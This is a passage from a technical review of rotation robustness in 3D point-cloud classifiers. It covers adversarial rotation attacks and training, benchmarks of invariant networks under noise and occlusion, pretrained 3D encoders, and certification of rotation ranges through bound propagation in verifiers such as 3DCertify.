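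On networks without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.5% to 99.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues report this as better than both earlier attacks, but the figures they list for those attacks match runs in which Zhao and colleagues limited the first to two tries and the second to seven gradient steps. With 1,000 steps, the second attack succeeded 98.9% to 100% of the time, though it also deforms the objects.

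ART-Point is mainly a training method, and the attack supplies its training data. Adversarial training optimizes network weights to keep the loss low under the worst rotation of each object. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained directly on its own attacked objects overfits to them, because the gradient search produces too narrow a set of rotations. They therefore pool the rotations found for each category and train on random draws from the pool. This works because a rotation that fools the network on one bench often fools it on others. They fill the pool only once, by attacking several different networks, to avoid repeating the attack and training many times.

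The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after training with random rotations and after ART-Point. "Unrotated" means the original test objects.

| Network and training | Unrotated | Random rotation | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, random rotations | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet, ART-Point | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++, random rotations | 82.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| PointNet++, ART-Point | 88.6% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
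| DGCNN, random rotations | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| DGCNN, ART-Point | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The rows for random training show that a classifier can do well on average but much worse under attack. DGCNN lost only two points under random rotation, but the attack lowered its score by another 20.

A network's accuracy under the worst rotation of each object cannot exceed its accuracy under random rotations, apart from sampling error. In the ART-Point rows, however, all three networks scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher under attack than under random rotations. The attack therefore missed rotations that random sampling found, and DGCNN's worst-case accuracy is below the reported 91.5%, possibly far below. The 91.5% also conflicts with the 6.6% attack success rate the paper reports for DGCNN. If that rate is the share of correctly classified objects whose label the attack changed, accuracy under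 attack should be about 85%.

ART-Point seems to improve accuracy under random rotation by 5 to 10 points over ordinary random training. The evidence that it helps against adversarial rotation is much weaker, because it trained the networks against the same kind of search that the test used.

### When gradient search fails

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) attacked PointNet by using gradients to choose Euler angles, limited to 0.3 radians (17 degrees). Random rotations in the same range already fooled PointNet, and the gradient attack did no better. The paper attributes this to the gradients carrying little useful information.

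*Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026) is a more recent comparison of search methods, although the search is for the best rotation instead of the worst. Given a randomly rotated object, the program looks for the rotation at which an ordinary network is most confident and uses the label from that pose. Park and Park compared gradient ascent with an evolution strategy, which draws a group of candidate rotations, ranks them by confidence and moves the next group towards the best ones.

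On ModelNet40, the network's accuracy was 12.8% without correction. With the same number of queries, gradient ascent raised it to 14.9% and the evolution strategy raised it to 35.4%. Choosing the pose using the true label gave 86.1%, so good poses existed for most objects and both searches often missed them. Park and Park attribute the difference to the many local peaks in confidence, where a gradient search gets stuck. A search for the worst rotation could instead minimize the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. It would probably have the same problem, so it should use many starting points and at least one method that doesn't rely on gradients.

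### Recent attacks and invariant networks

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target rotation-invariant 3D classifiers. Recent attacks concentrate on changing the object's shape and are mostly tested on ordinary networks. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which alters an object's topology, reports transfer success rates of 21.2% from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.9% from PointNet to DGCNN. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) creates its deformed objects using DGCNN and tests them on four other networks, including Point Transformer and Mamba3D.

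*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tests networks with built-in symmetry, but on images. Without adversarial training, networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers kept more of their accuracy under attack than standard ones. This is a reason to run the experiment in 3D, but only weak evidence about its outcome, because changing pixel values is very different from moving points.

*Hide in Thicket* (2024) may be the most suitable starting point for attacking an invariant 3D network. In each round, its attack searches for the rotation, shift and scale at which the current deformation fools the network least, then improves the deformation at that pose. This is meant to make the attack work on a physical object, which a sensor may see from any side. The resulting deformations depend little on orientation, which is the kind an invariant network is vulnerable to. If the network is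 exactly invariant, the attacker can skip the search over rotations and use that computation to improve the deformation.

### Reporting a failed search

A search that finds no label change shows only that the rotations it tried were harmless. The result depends heavily on the number of tries, and a short search can overstate robustness. The Thompson-sampling attack left 20% of DGCNN's objects correctly labeled after one try per object, but fewer than 3% after ten.

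The search also has to suit the defence. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* redesigned attacks around the published point-cloud defences of its time and reached 100% success. If a network relies on a standard pose, an adapted search would concentrate on objects with nearly equal principal axes, where the pose can change abruptly. If it relies on farthest-point sampling, the search would concentrate on objects with ties for the farthest point.

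A useful report states which transformations the search covered, the range of angles, how the program combines the transformations, and whether the search ran on the complete program or only on the network. It gives the number of objects, the reason for excluding any, the search methods, and the number of queries and restarts per object. It also shows how the search's success rate grew with the number of queries and restarts, since a curve that is still rising means the search stopped too early. Running the same search on a network known to be vulnerable shows whether the search works.

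The smallest score gap found for each object belongs in the report too. An object whose gap never fell below 5 gives more reassurance than one whose gap fell to 0.01, although both count as failed attacks.

After several searches, an object should count as correct only if the classifier labeled every tested version correctly, including the random rotations and the original pose. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and further searching can lower this bound but not raise it. An accurate summary might read: "For 500 objects classified correctly when upright, 28,000 grid rotations and 20 gradient searches per object changed no label, and the smallest score gap was 0.8." Writing "the classifier is robust to rotation" instead would make a claim about every rotation, including those not tested.

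## Noise, missing surfaces and unfamiliar data: the costs of built-in and trained invariance

Real scans of an object seldom differ only by a rotation. A depth camera adds an error to every coordinate, misses the surfaces that face away from it and often picks up part of the background. An invariance proof covers none of these changes, so a network can satisfy claim A for every input and still misclassify most noisy scans.

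The fullest evidence on these costs comes from the 2026 benchmark by Chowdhury and colleagues, who trained ten networks the same way and tested them under rotation, noise and occlusion.

### Ten networks on five datasets

PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and Point Transformer have no built-in rotation invariance. RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv get it from distances and angles, and VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN get it from vector features. The objects come from CAD models (ModelNet40 and ShapeNet), product scans (ABO), and scans of indoor objects (ScanObjectNN) and buildings (S3DIS). Each dataset contributed only ten categories, except S3DIS, which contributed seven. Bottles, vases and cones are missing, and their principal axes are the least stable, so the results probably overstate the performance of methods that rely on a standard pose.

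The rotation tests turn each object by 20 to 120 degrees about one of three axes. The noise tests add an independent Gaussian error to every coordinate, with a standard deviation σ between 0.005 and 0.05 for objects of radius 1. At σ = 0.05 a typical point moves by 0.08 and the whole cloud by about 2.8 (Frobenius norm), 28 times the earlier example bound of ε = 0.1. The occlusion tests keep only the points visible to a camera in a random direction. On ModelNet40 this leaves 638 of the 1,024 points at the mildest setting and 308 at the harshest.

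Chowdhury and colleagues applied these changes one at a time, so the noisy objects were still in their usual orientation, where a standard network does best. The benchmark has no figures for objects that are both noisy and rotated.

### Measuring drift

Every network in the benchmark turns an object X into an embedding z(X), a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and a linear classifier reads the label from it. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Drift is the similarity lost between a mild version of a change and the harshest one:

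D = cos(z(X), z(X_mild)) − cos(z(X), z(X_harsh))

For noise, the two versions have σ = 0.005 and σ = 0.05. If their similarities to the clean object are 0.95 and 0.42, the drift is 0.95 − 0.42 = 0.53.

For rotation, the drift measure compares 80 degrees with 120 degrees, so it misses any change that is complete by 80 degrees. PointMLP, which has no built-in invariance, had a drift of 0.000 on ABO for turns about the vertical axis and 0.277 when the objects were tilted. Drift can also be negative, as it was for PointNet on ModelNet40 about one axis (−0.210). Averaging over axes then hides part of the instability.

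On ModelNet40, RIConv and RIConv++ had drifts of −0.0003 and −0.0005 for rotations about the vertical axis, neither statistically different from zero. Drift for both Vector Neuron networks stayed below 0.0001 in every rotation test. For tilts, RIConv++ had a tiny but statistically detectable drift of 0.004.

In a separate sweep, which covers what the drift measure misses, Chowdhury and colleagues rotated 300 ModelNet40 test objects through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, about three fixed axes and one random axis per object, for a total of 144 conditions. The networks had received the extra training described below. VN-PointNet scored 87.3% and VN-DGCNN 84.3% in all 144 conditions, as expected under exact invariance. RIConv++ ranged from 90.7% to 94.7%, with no visible dependence on the angle.

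RIConv++ received the same 300 objects every time, but its accuracy varied by 4 percentage points, so it classified at least 12 objects correctly in one condition and incorrectly in another. The program must contain a step that depends on the rotation or on chance, such as a random start in farthest-point sampling. Chowdhury and colleagues take all these flat curves as confirmation that built-in invariance is exact, but the RIConv++ results don't support that conclusion.

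### Noise reverses the ranking

The table gives results on ModelNet40 after ordinary training. "Noisy" means σ = 0.05.

| Network | Built-in invariance | Noise drift | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | none | 0.105 | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| PointNet | none | 0.143 | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Point Transformer | none | 0.149 | 92.0% | 73.0% |
| VN-DGCNN | vector features | 0.154 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
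| PointMLP | none | 0.264 | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| VN-PointNet | vector features | 0.332 | 84.7% | 52.0% |
| RIConv | distances, angles | 0.447 | 90.3% | 43.7% |
| PointNet++ | none | 0.454 | 88.3% | 49.7% |
| RISurConv | distances, angles | 0.529 | 87.3% | 36.7% |
| RIConv++ | distances, angles, local axes | 0.537 | 91.3% | 30.3% |

Each network has its own embedding, so a drift of 0.5 in one may not be equivalent to a drift of 0.5 in another. The accuracy figures largely resolve this problem, because among the eight networks without vector features, the ranking by drift almost perfectly matches the ranking by lost accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97).

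Simple geometry suggests why noise distorts the distances and angles between neighbours so much. On a sphere of radius 1, 1,024 evenly spread points lie about 0.1 apart. Adding noise of σ = 0.05 to both ends of a line that short typically changes its direction by about 40 degrees, compared with about 5 degrees for a line of length 1. RIConv++ starts from neighbourhoods of 8 points, so its first layer receives angles that are mostly noise. PointNet++ has no built-in invariance but was nearly as fragile, and it also describes each neighbourhood relative to its centre. DGCNN links neighbours too, but it also keeps each point's own coordinates.

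The three networks built on distances and angles also rank among the most fragile on ShapeNet, ABO and ScanObjectNN. On S3DIS the differences shrink, and PointNet++ has the largest drift (0.880). Occlusion produces no such pattern. On ModelNet40, RISurConv has the smallest occlusion drift of all ten networks and RIConv++ has the largest.

### The invariance loss

Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained all ten networks, without changing their design, to give an object and its altered copies similar embeddings. The new loss for an object X with the correct label y is

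L = CE(f(X), y) + λ[1 − cos(z(X), z(T_r X))] + λ[1 − cos(z(X), z(T_n X))] + λ[1 − cos(z(X), z(T_o X))]

CE is cross-entropy, a standard classification loss that is small when the network assigns the correct label a high probability. T_r applies a uniformly random rotation to the object, T_n adds Gaussian noise, and T_o removes the points hidden from a random camera. Each bracket is 0 when the copy has the same embedding as the original and 1 when the two embeddings are perpendicular. The weight λ was 0.5, chosen in advance. In a network with exact built-in invariance, the rotation bracket is always 0, so among the brackets only those for noise and occlusion affect its training.

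A network could bring all three brackets to zero by giving every object the same embedding, and only the cross-entropy term penalizes this. With λ = 2, PointNet++ came close to doing so. Its noise drift fell to 0.009, but its accuracy on clean objects fell to 47.3%. RISurConv failed differently, and did so in all three repetitions of the training. At the standard weight, its accuracy on clean objects dropped from 89.2% to 75.3%. It dropped just as far when trained on the altered copies without the brackets, so the copies seem to have caused the drop. Phasing the brackets in over the first ten passes through the data restored its accuracy.

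The extra training raised RIConv++'s accuracy from 30.3% to 83.0% at σ = 0.05, and from 31.4% to 77.7% at the harshest occlusion setting. These tests use the same kinds of noise and occlusion as the training, so they don't show how the network handles other kinds of corruption.

### Why the gains stay close to the training

To test the networks on unfamiliar data, Chowdhury and colleagues used ModelNet40-C, a test set introduced in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022). It applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the ModelNet40 test objects. As a control, the team trained each network on the same altered copies with only the classification loss. The table shows averages over the ten networks for seven of the 15 types, with changes in percentage points.

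| Corruption | Accuracy after ordinary training | Change with the invariance loss | Change with altered copies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 36.4% | +13.4 | +17.0 |
| Occlusion | 43.4% | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Background points | 29.9% | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −1.1 | −5.6 |

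The brackets compare an object only with copies altered in three ways, so training does not constrain how the embedding responds to other alterations. Accuracy rose on the lidar and occlusion corruptions, which both remove surface, as T_o does. Accuracy on objects with added background points, which resemble none of the three alterations, stayed at about 30%, although it had the most room to rise. Training included Gaussian noise, but accuracy on noisy objects rose little because the networks already handled the milder noise in ModelNet40-C.

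The control shows that the gains come from the altered copies. The brackets mainly limit the loss of accuracy elsewhere. Without the brackets, accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on rotation, shear and other distortions, and the average over all 15 types stayed at 72.1%, whereas it rose to 74.0% with them.

Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern a law of narrow transfer, meaning that performance on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles the training and the network was doing badly on it. "Law" is a strong word for a rule that rests mainly on three corruption types (lidar, occlusion and background). Performance on impulse noise rose by 5.8 points, although they classify it as neither trained on nor in much need of improvement. The rule is still a sensible working assumption, since training against missing surfaces gives no reason to expect better performance on clutter.

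After this training, RIConv++ and PointMLP tied for the best average accuracy on ModelNet40-C, at 82.3%. An equivalence test put their difference within 1 point in either direction, inside the 2-point margin. The best network varied across three repetitions of the training, but RIConv++ was in the top two each time. The Vector Neuron networks did not improve on average and stayed near the bottom, at about 60%.

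### Is noise fragility intrinsic to invariance?

Earlier work on images raised similar conflicts. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) both present robustness as a balance between competing aims. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) trained image networks against small pixel changes and spatial changes together. In all but one setting, its best method did worse than networks specialized in one kind of change. The jointly trained networks had to learn both kinds of robustness from data, whereas a network with built-in invariance has only one left to learn. The image results are therefore a better guide to trained invariance than to built-in invariance.

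The best evidence in 3D that built-in invariance itself increases sensitivity to noise comes from comparing each Vector Neuron network with the ordinary network it derives from. VN-DGCNN had a larger noise drift than DGCNN on all five datasets, and VN-PointNet had a larger drift than PointNet on four of them. Neither Vector Neuron network uses the fragile angles between neighbours, so those angles can't explain the larger drift.

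Chowdhury and colleagues also tested canonicalization by turning each object into its principal-axis pose before passing it to the standard networks, without retraining them. Accuracy became almost independent of rotation, but average accuracy under strong noise fell from 68.3% to 52.7%. They conclude that canonicalization introduces the same fragility to noise, because noise disturbs the axes. Their figures only weakly support this. Accuracy on clean objects also fell, from 91.3% to 73.7%, because the networks had never been trained on objects in that pose. Noise lowered accuracy by 23 points without canonicalization and by 21 with it. Only DGCNN became clearly more sensitive to noise, losing 16 points instead of 9.

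Retraining results suggest that built-in invariance does not inherently weaken robustness to noise. With no change to the invariant design, RIConv's accuracy under strong noise rose from 43.7% to 82.3%, and RIConv++, which had trailed DGCNN by 54 points, reached 83.0%. DGCNN fell from 84.7% to 81.3%. RISurConv did not improve in the same way, but its results look like a training problem throughout. Its originally published accuracy was 95.6% on all 40 categories, and here it reached only 89.2% on ten. *Robust Deep 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that combines handcrafted invariant features with self-supervised pretraining, also reports gains under both noise and rotation with no loss on clean data.

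Making a network invariant to rotation doesn't have to make it more sensitive to displaced points. Take any network f whose output changes by at most L times the size of the displacement, and let F(X) be the average of f(XRᵀ) over all rotations R. F is exactly invariant. Rotating a displacement D gives DRᵀ, which has the same size, so each term of the average changes by at most L‖D‖, and so does F. However, averaging can reduce the gap between the scores of different categories, because it removes any clue that the orientation gave. This loss matters for upright objects, and may matter more when noise has blurred the shape. No program can compute the average exactly, but F is still a counterexample to a general law that invariance must increase sensitivity.

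Most of the fragility of RIConv and RIConv++ probably comes from their local features and from training on clean objects, while the smaller loss of accuracy in the Vector Neuron networks is still unexplained. The benchmark includes random noise but no adversarial noise, so it doesn't show which of these networks would best withstand an attack on the positions of the points. An adversary picks the most harmful displacement, and a network that tolerates a random displacement of total size 2.8 may fail under a chosen one many times smaller.

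### Learning every rotation from data

A standard network can also learn to tolerate rotation through augmentation, which is training on altered copies of objects with their labels unchanged. The benchmark's default augmentation rotated objects by up to 80 degrees about the vertical axis and up to 40 and 30 degrees about the other two axes. Chowdhury and colleagues widened all three ranges to 270 degrees either way, covering the full circle, and retrained the five standard networks. They kept the invariance loss, so the experiment measures the effect of wider augmentation on top of that loss.

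PointMLP came closest to RIConv++, with accuracy 3.7 points lower on average over the 144 conditions of the sweep and 6.7 points lower at worst. PointNet++ was furthest behind, at 10.4 points on average. The gaps hardly varied with the angle of rotation. For PointNet++, the gap was 10.3 points on unrotated objects, and for rotations about the vertical axis it was as large at the angles used in training as at the angles between them. An earlier sweep with only 30 objects seemed to show the standard networks falling behind at particular angles, but this pattern disappeared with 300 objects.

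Wider augmentation also lowered DGCNN's accuracy, from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under strong noise. A standard network that has to learn every rotation therefore shows part of the noise penalty that Chowdhury and colleagues found in invariant designs.

The sweep measures only average accuracy, so a claim about adversarial rotation still needs a worst-case search for each network, even one trained with ART-Point.

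### Pretrained encoders and 3D-language models

Many recent systems use an encoder trained on a large collection of point clouds, images and captions, so that a chair and the words "a chair" get similar embeddings. The encoder can then classify an object without further training by choosing the category name with the most similar embedding. Nguyen, de Silva Edirimuni and colleagues (2026) trained five such encoders on about 123,000 objects and compared them in *RI-Mamba*. The second test set, OmniObject3D, has more than 200 categories.

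| Encoder | Built-in invariance | ModelNet40, usual pose | ModelNet40, random rotation | OmniObject3D, usual pose | OmniObject3D, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBERT | none | 81.1% | 25.3% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| DuoMamba | none | 80.5% | 24.8% | 32.9% | 17.0% |
| RI-Transformer | yes | 78.3% | 78.7% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| RI-Mamba | yes | 76.7% | 76.5% | 34.4% | 34.5% |
| LocoTrans | yes | 73.1% | 73.0% | 21.6% | 21.4% |

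More data did not remove PointBERT's dependence on orientation. With about 52,000 training objects, it scored 73.2% in the usual pose and 16.9% after random rotation. More than doubling the data raised both scores by about 8 points and left the gap between them at about 56 points.

RI-Mamba aligns the whole object and each local patch to their principal axes, and directs each axis towards the side with more points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment makes the model sensitive to noise and to symmetric or nearly symmetric shapes. Its features should be identical before and after rotation, so its small differences in accuracy warrant the same software checks as those of RIConv++.

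*Adapting Point Cloud Analysis via Multimodal Bayesian Distribution Learning* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained encoders (ULIP, ULIP-2, OpenShape and Uni3D) on ModelNet-C, which is a different test set from ModelNet40-C. At the severity used, rotation lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, missing parts by 5 to 15 and noise by 12 to 49. ULIP-2 had the largest drop under noise, from 71.2% to 21.8%.

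The small effect of rotation in these figures is little evidence about rotation in general. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), which introduced ModelNet-C, limits its rotations to small angles on the grounds that objects in real applications are mostly seen from common viewpoints. Readers need to know the range of angles tested to interpret a "rotation" column in a robustness table.

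Zhu and colleagues improve these encoders by updating a statistical model of each category with every object that arrives. The average gain is 4 to 11 points, depending on the encoder, though ULIP-2 still reaches only 29.0% under noise. The method also complicates any claim of invariance because an object's label now depends on the objects before it, so a tester has to restore the same stored state before comparing two rotated versions.

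The evidence is thinner for models that answer questions in words about a 3D scene. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026) asked five models each question under four rotations of the viewpoint and counted the correct answers. For all five models, the share of questions that passed dropped steeply as the number of correct answers needed to pass rose from one to four. If a model's correctness did not depend on the rotation, that share would stay the same. Because the questions are about scenes, the result does not show how often such models mislabel single objects.

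### Choosing between built-in and trained invariance

Only built-in invariance can support the claim that no rotation changes the label of any input. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend it, despite its drawbacks, when objects tumble freely or scans arrive in arbitrary orientations. In their experiments, those drawbacks were small once RIConv++ had trained on noisy and partial objects. Without that training, RIConv++ would be a poor choice for a noisy sensor, even with a sound proof of invariance.

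When no adversary chooses the rotations, the choice of encoder depends on how often objects arrive out of their usual pose. By a rough estimate from the ModelNet40 figures for pretrained encoders, if a fraction p of objects arrives in random orientation, PointBERT's expected accuracy is (81.1 − 55.8p)%, while the rotation-invariant RI-Transformer stays at about 78.5%. RI-Transformer is more accurate once p exceeds about 5%. For RI-Mamba the threshold is about 8%, and on OmniObject3D RI-Mamba is more accurate than PointBERT even when every object is in its usual pose.

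A standard network is still a reasonable choice when objects stay close to upright, the noise is strong and retraining is not possible. DGCNN kept 84.7% accuracy under noise that reduced RIConv++ to 30.3%. The invariance claim should then specify the range of rotations it covers, such as 20 degrees of tilt.

Whichever design is chosen, the altered copies used in training should imitate the sensor that will supply the data, including its blind spots and the clutter it picks up. The final comparison should use scans that are both rotated and noisy. Published results for rotation alone and noise alone can't be added together, because in a network that is not exactly invariant, noise may move an axis or a neighbour only when the object is in certain poses.

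## Certifying a range of rotations with bounds propagated through the network

For a particular object, a network without built-in invariance can still satisfy claim B, which covers only a range of rotations. Lorenz and colleagues proved such claims for PointNet in 2021 with the program 3DCertify, which they present as the first verifier for point cloud models. It bounds each point's rotated positions with functions of the angle, propagates these bounds through the network's layers, and checks that the correct class always scores highest.

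### Enclosing a rotating point between two lines

A rotation by θ about the z axis moves a point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). The first two coordinates are nonlinear functions of θ, but the verifier needs linear functions because network layers are easy to analyse when their inputs are linear.

Taylor's theorem supplies a line and a bound on its error. If g(θ) is one coordinate and t is the middle of the range, then

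g(θ) = g(t) + g′(t)(θ − t) + ½ g″(ξ)(θ − t)²

for some unknown angle ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are a line and the third is the error. For the first coordinate, g″(ξ) = −x cos ξ + y sin ξ. The program doesn't know ξ, so it lets ξ and θ vary over the whole range and bounds each part of the error separately. Adding the smallest and largest possible error to the line gives two parallel lines with the true coordinate always between them.

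For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, the middle of the range is 0 and the line is 1 − θ, with θ in radians. Over this range cos ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sin ξ between −1 and 1, so g″(ξ) lies between −2 and 1. Half the squared angle is at most π²/8, about 1.23, so the error lies between −2.47 and 1.23, an interval about 3.70 wide. For rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, g″(ξ) lies between −1.09 and −0.91, half the squared angle is at most 0.0038, and the interval is about 0.004 wide.

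| Range | Bounds on the error | Width | Distance the coordinate actually covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | −2.47 to 1.23 | 3.70 | 2.41 |
| ±5° | −0.0041 to 0 | 0.0041 | 0.17 |
| ±1° | −0.00015 to 0 | 0.00015 | 0.035 |

At ±90 degrees the lines are useless, since two constants would enclose the coordinate more tightly. The true error lies between −1.57 and 0, but the bounds on it are wider, partly because the cosine, the sine and the squared angle are bounded separately, as if each could take its worst value at a different angle. At ±5 degrees the lines are about 40 times closer together than the best constants, and at ±1 degree they are more than 200 times closer.

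For the second coordinate, the line is 1 + θ and the error bounds are the same. The third coordinate doesn't change. The method is the same for several angles, but the error contains a second derivative for every ordered pair of angles, which gives nine terms for three axes. The method works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives, including twisting, tapering and combinations of these with rotation.

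### Carrying the bounds to the scores

A toy network shows why the lines are useful. Its score for the correct class is the sum of the point's first two coordinates, and its score for the only other class is always 1.992. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 5 degrees, the sum is 2 cos θ, which never falls below about 1.9924, so the label never changes.

| Bounds on the coordinates | Proven minimum of the correct score | Certificate |
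|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1.818 | no |
| Lines, whole range | 1.9917 | no |
| Lines, range split at 0° | 1.9923 | yes |

One coordinate rises as the other falls, but constant bounds don't capture this, so the verifier has to allow for both falling to 0.909 together. Linear bounds keep the relationship. Adding 1 − θ − 0.0041 and 1 + θ − 0.0041 cancels the angle and leaves 1.9917. This is still slightly below the true minimum of the sum, but splitting the range of angles in two closes most of the remaining gap.

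The verifier builds linear bounds for each layer of the network. Weighted sums cause no loss of precision, though a negative weight swaps the roles of the upper and lower bound. The bounds on a ReLU are exact if its input is known to be positive or known to be negative. If the input v can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier uses the line u(v − l)/(u − l) as the upper bound and either 0 or v as the lower one. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5v + 0.5, which allows an output of 0.5 at v = 0, where the true output is 0. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, this gap is only 0.05, so tight bounds on the points also reduce the loss at every later ReLU.

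To bound each neuron, the verifier replaces the neuron's inputs with their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the rotation angle is left, and only then inserts the range of angles. DeepPoly, the existing image verifier that Lorenz and colleagues mainly used, works this way. Finally, the verifier bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score. On ModelNet40, an object is certified if all 39 lower bounds are positive.

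The enclosure doesn't depend on the choice of verifier. For turns of up to 1 degree about the vertical axis without splitting, DeepPoly certified 97.8% of the correctly classified objects and a second verifier, LiRPA, certified 95.7%.

### Splitting the range

The width of the error interval is roughly proportional to the square of the range, so cutting a range into ten pieces makes the interval in each piece about a hundred times narrower. The verifier runs a separate proof for each piece, and if all of them succeed, the label is constant over the whole range.

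Lorenz and colleagues also certified rotations about all three axes. In a test that apparently used no splitting, they certified 73.9% at ±1 degree but only 8.7% at ±1.5 degrees. With splits of 2 degrees per axis, they certified 69.6% at ±2 degrees.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes. With 2-degree pieces, covering ±60 degrees takes 60 proofs for one axis, 3,600 for two and 216,000 for three. In one test, a proof for an object with 64 points took 56 seconds on average. At that rate, covering ±60 degrees would take about an hour per object for one axis and 140 days for three. Covering every possible rotation would take about 2.9 million pieces and five years of computing. For most objects the proof would then fail, because a PointNet trained on upright objects mislabels many tilted ones.

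Certifying an object over the full circle about the vertical axis would take only 180 pieces, or about three hours. If it succeeded, it would prove that the classifier's prediction for that object is the same at every angle about that axis. Lorenz and colleagues stopped at ±60 degrees, a third of the circle.

### Pooling over a thousand points

PointNet takes the maximum of each of 1,024 features over all the points, and this step is the hardest to bound. A lower bound is easy to find because the maximum is at least as large as any of its inputs. For the upper bound, DeepPoly uses the largest value that any input can reach. This constant does not depend on the angle, so errors that would have cancelled in later layers add up.

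Suppose the verifier must bound the maximum of two values, x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 1. Lorenz and colleagues instead consider two cases, x₁ larger and x₂ larger, and compute the smallest convex region that contains both. One side of this region gives the upper bound 0.25 + 0.75x₂. When x₂ is 0, this bound is 0.25, while DeepPoly's is still 1. If one input is certain to exceed all the others, the maximum equals that input and no precision is lost.

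Computing the convex region takes exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, so the program pools the inputs in small groups, then pools the results, and so on. With groups of 4, 8 and 12, it certified the same 93.5% of objects with 64 points, but the time per object rose from 56 to 119 seconds. Larger groups took more than three hours.

The table shows the share of correctly classified objects certified without splitting for rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis. Each size has its own trained network.

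| Points | DeepPoly's pooling bound | Improved pooling bound | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 2.4 |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 2.2 |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 8.9 |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% | 15.6 |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% | 9.0 |

The improvement is real, but certification still falls by more than half between 64 and 1,024 points. A later formula suggests why. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the convex region with a bound that can be written down directly. Let xᵢ be the input with the largest upper limit uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower limit, and let uⱼ be the second-largest upper limit. If no input is certain to be the largest, then

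max ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This holds because the other inputs never exceed uⱼ, so the true maximum is at most the larger of xᵢ and uⱼ. That larger value stays at uⱼ until xᵢ exceeds uⱼ, then rises with xᵢ, and the formula is the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. In the two-value example, the formula again gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

The slope is (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ). Among a thousand points, several are likely to have nearly the same upper limit, which makes the slope small. If the two largest upper limits are 1 and 0.98 and lᵢ is 0.9, the slope is 0.2. As the slope approaches 0, the bound approaches DeepPoly's constant. Tighter limits on each point's features would help more than a better pooling formula, and the simplest way to get them is to split the rotation range into smaller pieces.

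The formula uses only the two largest upper limits, so it requires no groups and almost no extra time. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it certified larger perturbations than 3DCertify's pooling bound on ten of 11 image networks, by up to 40%, and ran up to five times as fast. They also built the formula into 3DCertify and applied it to PointNet. It should work equally well for rotation, because the pooling step depends only on the limits of its inputs and not on what moved the points.

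### How far the certificates reach

The main rotation results come from PointNet without its T-Nets, the small networks that predict an aligning transformation. The clouds had 64 points, and data preparation included random rotations about the vertical axis. Lorenz and colleagues mention no adversarial training or training for provable robustness in these tests. The table compares their Taylor bounds with plain constant bounds and with finer constant bounds that they adapted from work on images. All figures are shares of the correctly classified objects.

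| Axes | Range per axis | Pieces | Constant bounds | Finer constant bounds | Taylor bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% |
| Vertical | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% |
| Two | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| Two | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% |
| Three | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| Three | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 test objects, of which the network classified 92 correctly. If so, 95.7% means 88 certified objects, and certified accuracy was 88% for ±60 degrees. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 80% to 94%. For ±5 degrees about three axes, certified accuracy was 54%.

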